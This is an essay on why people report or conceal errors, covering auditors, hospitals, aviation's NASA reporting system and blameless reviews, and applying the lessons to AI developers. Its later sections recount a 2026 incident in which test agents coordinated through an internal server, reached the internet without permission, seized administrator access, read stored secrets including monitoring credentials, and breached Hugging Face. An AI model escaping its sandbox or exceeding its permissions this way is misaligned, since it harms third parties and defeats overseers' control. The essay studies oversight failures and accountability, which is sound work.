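In the punitive company, the harsher penalty leads the engineer to report the failure but doubles the engineer's loss from having noticed it, from 5 to 10. That would give an engineer there a stronger reason not to read the logs. In the forgiving company, the harsher penalty changes nothing because the engineer was going to report anyway. Severe penalties for concealment therefore do the most damage in organizations that also punish reports.

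The engineer gains from noticing a failure only if *b* is larger than *pS*, which here means that *p* must be below 0.1. *K*, the penalty for silence, does not appear in that condition, so raising it cannot make people want to look. They may still look out of curiosity or professional pride, but the company is then relying on those motives to outweigh the incentives it has set.

Whether total reports rise depends on which effect is larger. Team A, in the earlier example, had 100 failures, noticed half of them and reported 40% of those, which made 20 reports. Suppose a harsh rule against concealment doubled the share reported to 80%, but people looked for failures less and the share noticed fell from 50% to 20%. The team would then file only 16 reports, because staff would notice far fewer failures even though they reported most of them.

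One partial remedy is to require people to check for errors. It is much easier to verify that an engineer reviewed last night's logs than that the engineer noticed something in them. But a cursory review would satisfy such a rule, and a rule cannot make someone suspicious.

Severe penalties also discourage people from reporting a failure they first hid. An engineer who hid a failure on Monday and regrets it on Friday would have to admit the concealment as well as the failure, and the larger the penalty *K*, the stronger the reason to keep quiet for good.

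### Auditors in open and blame climates

Gold and colleagues directly tested how auditors decide whether to report an error by giving every participant in an experiment the same kind of error to report or leave alone. They published the experiment as *Error Management in Audit Firms* (2014), but the figures here come from their 2010 working paper.

The participants were 198 auditors from a large accounting firm in Germany, with about ten months of audit experience on average. Each read about a fictional audit in which they had to tidy up a client's file before the final quality check and learned that a calculation about the client's stock was wrong. Correcting it brought the known overstatement of the client's income to €998,000, just under the €1 million threshold the auditors had set for a material error. The client's president wanted no adjustments unless they were absolutely necessary,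 and the partner in charge of the office wanted as few as possible.

The researchers randomly varied three features of the case. The office had either an open climate or a blame climate. Either the participant or a colleague at the same level, named Andreas Meyer, had made the error. The error was either faulty arithmetic or a missing step in the analysis. Participants then rated how likely they were to report the problem to someone responsible, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

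| Average willingness to report | Open climate | Blame climate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8.78 | 8.33 | 0.45 |
| A colleague's error | 8.91 | 7.86 | 1.05 |
| The participant's own error | 8.65 | 8.80 | −0.15 |
| Faulty arithmetic | 9.09 | 8.14 | 0.95 |
| A missing step | 8.48 | 8.53 | −0.05 |

The three positive differences are statistically significant, and the two negative ones are not. Because the researchers assigned the climates at random, the description of the office very likely caused the overall difference.

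Surprisingly, climate made no difference to people's willingness to report their own errors. If a blame climate worked mainly by making people afraid for themselves, it should have had its largest effect on those reports. Gold and colleagues had predicted some effect, though a smaller one than for colleagues' errors, because they expected a norm against telling on colleagues to matter most in a blame climate. In an office that punishes mistakes, reporting Meyer's error gets him into trouble, so the *S* in the inequality includes that harm and perhaps the hostility of everyone who likes him. Auditors may also have thought it riskier to hide their own errors than a colleague's, because they had prepared the working papers themselves.

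The timing of the discovery also discourages reporting, because a supervisor had already reviewed the file and would be exposed to criticism too. An engineer who finds a fault in an AI model after several teams have approved it is in much the same position. The person who notices an AI failure often did not cause it, so many AI failures resemble Meyer's error more than the participant's own. The experiment suggests that climate matters for reporting such errors.

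A third of the participants chose the maximum score of 10, which left little room for an open climate to raise the average. An earlier pilot with 176 auditors from five other firms had fewer people at the top of the scale and a larger gap between climates, with averages of 7.01 in the open climate and 5.62 in the blame climate. Contrary to the main experiment, the pilot's gap was larger in the version without the arithmetic slip (2.14) than in the version with it (0.82), though the comparison is not exact because both pilot versions contained an extra conceptual error. Both studies found an overall effect of climate, but the evidence on which types of error it affects is inconsistent.

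These ratings also show only what people said they would do after reading about an imaginary office. To check whether participants were flattering themselves, the researchers asked what their peers would do, and found no significant difference between the two sets of answers. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants may have flattered their peers too.

*Walking the Talk?*, a study of auditors' attitudes by Gold, Detzen and colleagues, gives more reason for doubt. It found that auditors say they are open to learning from errors but react defensively because they fear repercussions. The paper attributes this partly to how heavily firms and regulators emphasize preventing errors. If auditors exaggerate their candour most in offices where candour is dangerous, the true effect of a blame climate is larger than the experiment indicates.

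Like psychological safety, the error climate in an audit firm seems to be local. According to Queen's School of Business' *For Auditors, the Blame Game is the Losing Game*, the response to a mistake depends largely on the individual office and much less on the firm's norms.

### Accidents that employees do not report

In studies of workplace accidents, workers can describe what they did, which is usually better evidence than what they say they would do. A worker who has been hurt also knows that something happened, so these studies largely avoid the main problem with the hospital figures, which is that staff may not recognise an error.

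Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University, has studied under-reporting in several industries. In 2008, she, Brubaker and Barsotti found that construction companies with a poor safety climate had significantly higher rates of under-reporting. In 2010, she and Estrada tested whether safety climate and supervisors' enforcement of safety practices affect how much employees under-report, according to Washington State University's *Workplace Safety Publications*.

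In a later, larger study, *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, Probst (2015) surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organizations. She analysed individuals and organizations at separate levels, which allows a supervisor's influence to be distinguished from that of the whole organization. According to CybSafe's summary, supervisors' enforcement of safety predicted under-reporting more consistently than the organization's safety climate did. Supervisors' influence was weaker in organizations with a good safety climate. Employees there may rely less on one supervisor's habits when they judge what will happen after a report.

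Employees supplied these answers themselves. People forget minor accidents, and some may not admit that they concealed one. But admitting past silence is unflattering, so an admission is probably more trustworthy than a promise to be honest in future. A bigger weakness is that the same person describes both the supervisor and the accidents, so someone who dislikes the supervisor may describe both more negatively.

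Another approach starts from records that employers do not control. *Using Emergency Department Surveillance Data to Assess Occupational Injury and Illness Reporting* (Marsh, Reichard and colleagues) describes two studies that sampled patients from a surveillance system based in US hospital emergency departments. Researchers asked these patients whether they had told their employers about their injuries, and what had encouraged or discouraged them. The studies still relied on patients to answer truthfully about reporting, but the hospital records independently established that the injuries existed. The method would miss injuries too minor for an emergency department, which are probably the easiest to conceal.

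### Fear and futility

People may also stay silent because they think a report will change nothing, a belief called *futility*. Fear and futility both lead to silence, but in the inequality fear raises *pS*, while futility lowers *b*.

The benefit of a report can be written as

$$b = aV - c$$

where *a* is the chance that someone acts on the report, *V* is what the resulting fix is worth to the person reporting, and *c* is the time and trouble of reporting. With *V* = 5, *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.6, the benefit is 2, as in the first example. If the engineer thinks there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will act, *b* falls to −0.5.

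Now suppose that nobody would ever punish the report or discover the silence. Both penalty terms are then zero, so the engineer reports only if *b* is positive, which requires *a* to be above 0.2. An engineer with *a* = 0.1 stays silent despite having nothing to fear, so a policy against punishing reports would not change that engineer's decision.

Surveys of hospital staff suggest that a sense of futility about reporting is a serious problem. Richter, McAlearney and Pennell (2015), in *Evaluating the effect of safety culture on error reporting*, analysed US hospital staff's answers to a standard safety culture questionnaire. Feedback about errors and organizational learning were most strongly associated with staff's perception that people report errors frequently. Some managers did not seem to recognize how much their visible support mattered.

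Studies in Lebanon and China used similar scales and also found that feedback mattered most. The first column below comes from *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, on Lebanese hospitals, and the second from *Patient safety culture in Peking University Cancer Hospital in China*, which covered 1,562 staff.

| Aspect of safety culture | Lebanon: coefficient for perceived reporting frequency | Peking: correlation with perceived reporting frequency |
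|---|---|---|
| Feedback and communication about errors | 0.366 | 0.41 |
| Organizational learning | 0.159 | 0.26 |
| Openness of communication | 0.044 | 0.33 |
| Non-punitive response to error | 0.040 | 0.17 |

Unlike the Peking correlations, the Lebanese coefficients adjust for the other aspects of culture, so the two columns are not comparable. Within each column, feedback is much more strongly linked to reporting than a non-punitive response is. In Lebanon, the coefficient for a non-punitive response narrowly missed statistical significance. In Peking, differences in feedback could account for about 17% of the variation in perceived reporting (0.41 squared), compared with 3% for a non-punitive response.

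Fear of punishment may still matter. In the Lebanese hospitals, the scale for non-punitive response received one of the lowest scores. If nearly everyone expects punishment, that expectation varies too little to explain much of the difference in reporting, even if fear is suppressing reports everywhere. More reporting may also lead to more feedback, because a hospital cannot give feedback on reports that nobody files.

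Another limitation is that the measure of reporting relies on staff's answers about how often people report events, and the US version covers near misses and errors that caused no harm. People are least likely to be punished for these errors and most need a reason to bother reporting them. Fear of punishment could easily matter more when a patient has died.

How often people report errors may follow a different pattern from how often staff think they do. Denny (2017), in *Medical Error Reporting and Patient Safety*, compared the two using the same US questionnaire. Communication and feedback, teamwork, support from leaders and less fear of retribution were all positively associated with how often staff thought people reported near misses and harmless errors. But these factors had little positive relationship with the number of events staff said they had reported themselves.

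One explanation is that people in a pleasant workplace assume that everyone reports. Another is that the number of reports also depends on how many errors a person encounters. Denny found some support for this in a second study, at a network of cancer hospitals, where adding length of service and contact with patients to the analysis explained more of the variation in the number of reports. Whether staff understood what to report and how easy the system was to use also made a modest contribution to the number of reports.

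Wawersik and Palaganas's 2022 literature review, *Organizational factors that promote error reporting in healthcare*, lists blame culture as a barrier to reporting, along with poor communication, burnout and leaders who resist change. An exhausted nurse whose managers never change anything has reasons to stay silent that have little to do with punishment.

Feedback is an easy place to start. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Benefits When Hospitals Provide Feedback to Staff Who Report Errors* describes a study led by Jonathan Burlison of St. Jude, a children's research hospital, that used a very large set of survey data. One of his colleagues suggested thanking staff for the time they spent on a report and telling them what the hospital was doing in response. The engineer could get a short message that the security team had corrected the network template and found the same gap in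 four other tests.

An organization can send such a message only if it has done something. In the 2012 hospital study, HHS OIG found that 28 of the 40 events staff reported led to an investigation and five led to a policy change. Some of the others may have needed only a local fix, or none. But a nurse in one of those hospitals who expected a report to change nothing would often have been right.

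## Protected reporting and the limits of not blaming

Aviation regulators have tried for more than half a century to make it safer to report errors. In the United States, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to a government agency and, under certain conditions, avoid any penalty.

### How aviation's confidential reporting works

The American system separates the agency that collects reports from the agency that punishes people. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules.

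The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can send NASA a report. The form includes a strip with the reporter's identity and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does not, they stamp the strip with the time and return it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people named in the report. Before the strip goes back, an analyst can phone the reporter for details. Analysts did this for about one report in six in 1979 (Eisenbraun, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1980).

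Reporters get confidentiality and sometimes a waiver of penalties. Confidentiality means that the FAA does not ask NASA for reports and cannot use them as evidence against anyone. The waiver matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example because a controller saw it on radar. The FAA may still record the violation, but it does not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

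- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

In the earlier model of the decision to report, confidentiality lowers the chance that a report leads to punishment. The waiver also makes silence riskier, because a pilot who stays silent has no receipt to show if someone else noticed.

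Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still on them. If two pilots make the same mistake and only one has an accident, that pilot loses both protections. This is hard to justify as fair, but an accident will probably bring an investigation anyway, so the authorities depend less on a voluntary report than they do after a near miss.

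Reports can lead to fixes before anyone is hurt. Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers cleared the pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then gave a heading over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. This was the second such incident reported. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

A single airline might not have spotted that pattern. The crash of a TWA airliner in the mountains of Virginia in December 1974, which killed 92 people, helped prompt the system's creation. According to NASA (2021), pilots had told their own company about the hazard, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines.

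Anonymity makes reports harder to check, because once NASA has returned the identification strip, it can no longer ask the reporter what happened. The FAA's head complained in 1979 that much of the information was unverified and nearly a year old.

### Report counts when protection changed

The FAA tried immunity before it involved NASA. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that many near collisions might be going unreported because people feared punishment. From 1 January 1968, the agency promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report revealed a violation. Its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the promise to the end of 1971.

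Near-miss reports averaged 1,620 a year while the immunity lasted and fell to 231 in 1972, according to McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*. If people noticed as many near misses in 1972 as in an average year under immunity, and each report described a different one, they reported at most 14% of the near misses they noticed in 1972 (231 divided by 1,620).

Some of the fall may have had other causes. The immunity was part of a special study with its own publicity and postage-free forms. The immunity also gave pilots who might have broken a rule a reason to report a doubtful near miss, which would have inflated the earlier counts. McKenzie and Shughart warn that near-miss figures are highly sensitive to the reporting system and to media and congressional attention. They give no count from before 1968, so readers can't tell from their figures whether reports rose when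 the immunity began.

Accounts also differ on when the immunity ended. Eisenbraun writes that the FAA revoked it after about a year and that reports then fell dramatically. The FAA's chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), gives the end of 1971, which fits the 1972 figure. According to the chronology, the FAA saw no need to continue because later data had confirmed the findings from 1968.

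Record-keeping errors can also change the counts, as Moore (1987) explained to Congress in *Aviation Safety*. After the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA often cited a fall in near-miss reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the database. The FAA raised its total for 1984 from 299 to 589 and acknowledged that near misses had been rising since the strike. An error of that size could not by itself explain the sevenfold fall in 1972, but it is a reason not to treat the exact ratio as a measure of fear.

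The next change suggests that who receives the reports also matters. In 1975 the FAA started a broader programme, which again offered immunity but attracted few reports. The Air Line Pilots Association had wanted a third party to handle them. When NASA took over in 1976, the number of reports rose about tenfold, to more than 5,000 a year, according to Eisenbraun. The FAA had already offered immunity, so immunity is unlikely to explain most of the rise. Pilots distrusted the FAA partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data from the earlier near-miss study.

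But when NASA arrived, pilots' and controllers' organizations, which had opposed the FAA's programme, also agreed to recommend the new one to their members. The figure of a tenfold rise comes from a congressional hearing at which several witnesses were defending the system.

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of the reports it received, and in 1998 the authority received half as many as in 1996, according to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007). Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, the new system requires people to report incidents, gives them immunity from penalties, and makes it an offence to breach confidentiality. A Danish paper for the ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, described a "clear improvement in reporting" after two years.

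The law introduced compulsory reporting, immunity and confidentiality together, so a rise after 2001 cannot be attributed to any one of them. The fall after 1997 is easier to interpret because the main change was that outsiders could read the reports, but the comparison is still between only two years.

Reporting can also fall when no one is punished. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Reports from Dutch controllers then fell by half, according to Moxon in FlightGlobal. This looks like a chilling effect, since at most three of the controllers who stopped reporting had been charged.

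Dekker and Laursen conclude that systems that switched to confidentiality "all show a huge increase" in willingness to report. One of their sources is an account of the Danish system, so their conclusion is not independent of the Danish evidence. Other increases are harder to attribute to non-punitive reporting. US reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 1,895 in the year ending September 2011 to 4,394 the next year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA had adopted non-punitive reporting, but some facilities had also begun to detect the events automatically.

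Together, these comparisons make it likely that people report less when they expect a report to be used against them. But none of the comparisons had a control group, so they do not give a reliable estimate of how much more people report when a regulator promises immunity.

### The case against immunity

Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver in 1979. He proposed keeping reports confidential but letting the FAA punish violations it learned about from other sources. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said.

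According to Eisenbraun, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the waiver prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond argued that enforcement had lost its deterrent effect and that the FAA learned little new from the reports.

Defenders of the system admitted that some pilots abused it but thought the damage was small. John Burton, a congressman who oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked actions failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. Another 40% involved deficiencies in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. Only about 3% of all reports concerned enforcement matters, so removing the waiver might have discouraged many useful reports to punish a few people.

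The defenders also pointed out that none of the abuses involved an accident, injury or death. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the waiver never covered accidents. Neither side showed whether the waiver made accidents more or less common.

The compromise later that year kept the waiver but narrowed it. The original waiver had protected everyone involved in an incident as soon as anyone reported it. The new one protected only the person who filed the report, and only if the FAA had not found that person in violation before. The FAA could also finish its investigation and record a violation.

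The change made it less attractive to report an incident involving a colleague. A pilot who reported a shared mistake used to protect the whole crew, but under the new rule the others had to file their own reports to be protected. The German auditors in the earlier experiment were less willing to report a colleague's error in a blame climate, which suggests that protecting only the reporter doesn't address one of the main reasons people stay silent.

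### Blameless reviews in software companies

Software companies use a less formal kind of protection when they investigate outages. Google's engineers popularized it in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, and the retailer Etsy had described a similar practice in 2012. After an outage, the engineers involved write a postmortem, which gives a timeline, the effect on users, the causes and a list of repairs with a person responsible for each. Colleagues review the draft, and the company shares the final version widely so that other teams can check their own systems.

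People writing a blameless incident review assume that everyone involved acted in good faith on the information they had. If a colleague deleted a database, they ask why the command looked safe, why the system accepted it and why the backup failed, rather than calling the colleague careless. The colleague can then describe exactly what they typed and what they expected to happen, which is often the information the company needs to prevent a repeat.

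Jan Hagen is a management professor who studies error management in aviation. In Global Network Perspectives' *What Can Aviation Teach Business About Managing Errors?*, he said that companies lose out by looking for a culprit, because managers punish one person and conclude that they have learned the lesson. Asked whether standards fall without the fear of blame, he replied that the question "implies a low view of people" and that people who feel safe to speak up become more responsible. He also said that error management is not the right tool for negligence or poor motivation.

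A postmortem gives staff less protection than a report to NASA. Colleagues usually know who typed the command, and the employer that promises not to blame that person also decides on promotions and dismissals. A postmortem also starts with a failure that people already know about, so it does little to bring out a near miss that only one engineer saw, though it can improve the account of an outage that thousands of customers noticed.

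### Just culture

A just culture offers less protection than a blameless review because it still allows discipline for some conduct. The version that many American hospitals use comes largely from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, who distinguished between honest errors, risky habits and recklessness.

| Conduct | Example at an AI company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An engineer mistypes a firewall setting | Console the engineer and make the mistake harder to repeat |
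| Risky habit | A team routinely skips a slow isolation check because nothing has ever gone wrong | Coach the team and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | An engineer knows that agents are escaping through a gap and leaves it open to meet a deadline | Discipline the engineer |

The response depends on what the person did rather than the harm it caused. The mistyped setting is an honest error even if it lets an agent damage a customer's systems, and the engineer is reckless to leave the known gap open even if nothing happens.

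The psychologist James Reason popularized a *substitution test* for deciding whether an individual is to blame. The investigator considers whether a competent peer with similar training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, replacing the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat, and the organization should look for the cause elsewhere.

The test compares people's actions with normal practice, which may not be safe. If every engineer at a company skips the isolation check, anyone who skips it will pass. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's finding that systems tend to drift towards higher risk and that their defences degrade under pressure to cut costs. An engineer who passes the test because everyone takes the same shortcut has exposed a problem for management to fix.

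Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, objects that just culture depends on who decides which conduct is acceptable. An engineer may call a skipped check normal practice, while a manager who has to explain the failure to customers may call it reckless. The label also depends on whose account people believe and on how obvious the danger looks in hindsight. A manager who set the engineer's deadline has an interest in finding the engineer reckless.

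According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dekker's remedy is to agree on a procedure in advance. The procedure should be separate from performance reviews, explain how people reach their judgements, and allow appeals. It should involve people from across the organization who understand the work. Staff should also have a say in who chooses the judges, because otherwise management can control the outcome through its appointments. Such a procedure makes the decision fairer, but people must still draw a line, and reasonable judges may disagree about where.

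In American aviation, the FAA both enforces the rules and judges whether a violation was inadvertent. Its published list of factors for choosing a penalty includes the "attitude of the violator". Pilots can at least read the criteria beforehand, whereas a company that promises its engineers fairness without defining recklessness gives them no criteria to read.

Evidence that just culture improves safety is limited. In a 2018 assessment of US hospitals, Marc Edwards found that most surveyed hospitals had adopted it and many respondents thought it had helped. But he found no association between adoption and better results on quality and safety measures, and hospital staff still tended to see the response to errors as punitive. Just culture may still work when managers follow it, because hospitals reported their own adoption and some may have held a training course and then disciplined people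 much as before. But the assessment is a good reason not to treat a written policy as evidence that the error climate has changed.

### Blaming the model

All of these practices assume that the one closest to the failure is human. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the immediate actor is a model, which a company can retrain or switch off but cannot usefully discipline. Blaming the model might seem harmless because it gets no employee into trouble.

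Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped found the field of system safety, would still reject an investigation that stopped at blaming the model, just as she would reject one that stopped at blaming an engineer. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* draws from her work the lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety". Investigators should try to understand how the whole system contributed to a loss, not "who or what to blame for it".

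Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, criticise the same habit for a different reason. They argue that words such as "rogue" and "autonomous" hide the decisions of managers, who set an agent's goals and the limits on what it can do. They warn that investigators who start with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it.

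Their example is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. They assembled this sequence largely from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and researchers traced the activity to about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | Staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
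| 5 July | Another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system | Made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face | Confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July and shut down the research models on 23 July |

OpenAI found one last version of a model still running on 29 July, 64 days after the first observation.

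OpenAI's descriptions give the models a larger role. When it first acknowledged its part in the breach, it said a combination of its models had driven the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But it did not blame the models alone. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes the lesson that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

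The dispute is partly about whether developers can control such agents. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats the breach as a warning that AI systems are increasingly autonomous and that developers have trouble containing them. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled its agents.

The sequence of events supports Nguyen and colleagues on one important point. People at OpenAI had at least three opportunities to stop the tests before the breach. On 7 July, the company chose to restart the tests after learning that agents had taken over an internal system, and calling the agents rogue does not explain that choice.

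The models' behaviour still matters. A weaker model in the same environment might never have found a way out, and other developers need to know why this one did. Studying the behaviour can also reveal management decisions that contributed to it. IAPS cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to such incidents. If those reports are correct, the models' conduct was partly the result of an earlier decision by the company.

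Investigators can test part of this directly by putting other models in copies of the same environment, which is a literal version of the substitution test. If most models break out, the environment is probably at fault, but if only one does, its training deserves more attention. Neither result would explain why the company ran the original model there with reduced safeguards.

### Blaming the engineer

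Blaming an employee can end an investigation just as early. The staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue are easy to blame because their advice looks poor in hindsight, but they did not yet know about the takeover of 5 July or the breach. An investigator would also need to find out what rules they had for stopping a test, who had the authority to stop it and how a delay would have affected them. Dismissing them would leave the next people who see an alert working under the same conditions.

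A 2018 crash shows how an organization's part in a failure can be overlooked. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, most press coverage focused on the driver. Federal investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for problems that replacing her would not have fixed: inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency.

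The other crash killed a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016. Tesla first said that neither the Autopilot software nor the driver had noticed the white side of a truck against a bright sky. That account left out the company's design choices. The investigators found that Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla's guidance warned against.

Identifying the responsible company does not seem to be enough to hold it to account either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database and found public responses from developers, deployers or others in only 48. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. The database relies on news coverage and began tagging responses only in 2023, so the true share could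 be higher.

### Learning without giving up accountability

Leveson agrees with Nguyen and colleagues that an investigation should extend to management, but they differ over what should happen next. Leveson wants to know how the system failed so that engineers and managers can change it, while Nguyen and colleagues want law enforcers to hold the company liable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* argues that these aims are compatible, and that people misread system safety when they think it shifts responsibility from people to systems.

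Removing blame is harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. Blameless reviews were meant to protect people with little power from bosses who wanted a culprit. When executives apply the same language to their own decisions, they excuse the people who set the deadlines and wrote the rules. A review that does not blame the engineer should still identify the decisions that put the engineer in that position and who had the authority to make them.

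Enforcement can also make companies less candid. The US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face breach. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nearly everything known about the breach comes from a few documents. Two of these came from OpenAI. If its account of the missed warnings becomes the main evidence against it, other developers may disclose less about their own incidents.

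Aviation rules protect the report but not everything it describes. Under similar rules, an engineer who reported the unauthorized internet access on 26 May would have been safe from punishment for an honest mistake. The breach itself would have counted as an accident, so regulators could still have examined the decision to restart the tests. But the AI industry has no equivalent of NASA to receive these reports, so an engineer who finds such a failure will usually have to report it to the company that might punish them.

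## Employee reporting inside AI developers

OpenAI missed its first chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach more than six weeks before it happened. Employees had separately told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times. OpenAI has published enough to show roughly where the warnings stopped, but it has disclosed much less about why they stopped there.

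### Who knew what before the breach

OpenAI runs many tests in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. In many of them, agents had no permission to use the internet or talk to each other, but they could download approved software from an internal server. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server worked as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could use the server without hacking anything.

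By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. In describing this, OpenAI does not identify the team or say what it did next.

A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, went further and gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scans of the internal network. Responders traced the scans to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

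Responders discovered the takeover only after the agents' heavy use crashed the server late on 4 July. On 5 July they found an administrator-level compromise and took the server offline. They then removed the shared login from new tests, blocked the flaw behind the takeover and brought a rebuilt server online. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC.

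According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point or grasp why it mattered that agents were communicating. Rebuilding the server wiped the board as a side effect, although OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage.

| | Message board | Internet access | Takeover of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team in late May | Saw an agent using it | Saw instances of it | Had not happened yet |
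| Responders on 27 June | Found it | Not mentioned in OpenAI's account | Had happened the day before, but came to light on 5 July |
| Leaders on 5–6 July | Did not know about it | Did not understand its implications | Knew about it |

Each observation could have seemed minor to the people who made it. An agent leaving notes might look like a curiosity, and a network scan during a hacking test might look like a model doing its assignment. A compromised server is a familiar security problem that engineers know how to patch. But someone who knew about all three would have realized that agents were sharing what they learned and could take control of the systems that OpenAI relied on to contain them. That person would have had good reason to object to restarting the tests two days later.

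The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The two companies connected the events 55 days after 26 May.

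### What the published accounts leave out

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that an OpenAI team saw the message board in late May and decided not to interfere, halt work or report it to their superiors. But OpenAI's wording establishes only that a team observed the activity. The team may have told a manager who did nothing, or it may not have realized there was a decision to make. The only decision to let a test continue that OpenAI describes was on 27 June. Mowshowitz also complains that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning, which is the main reason it remains unclear whether the team decided not to act in May.

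The outside investigation cannot settle the question either. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and reasoning, not the staff. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the late-May sighting. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, which would also exclude the 27 June alert and the takeover.

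OpenAI set those limits. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) accept that OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons, such as the size of the task, but object that the company whose model escaped decided what investigators saw. The account of who knew what therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI.

OpenAI judged its response slightly differently in two documents published on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post says "should have". The blog post's wording admits a failing rather than just a missed opportunity. The difference may be accidental, but a company that expects investigations has a reason to prefer the weaker wording in its formal account.

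### Employees who warned about monitoring

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that, months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the story, the Times saw the messages, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

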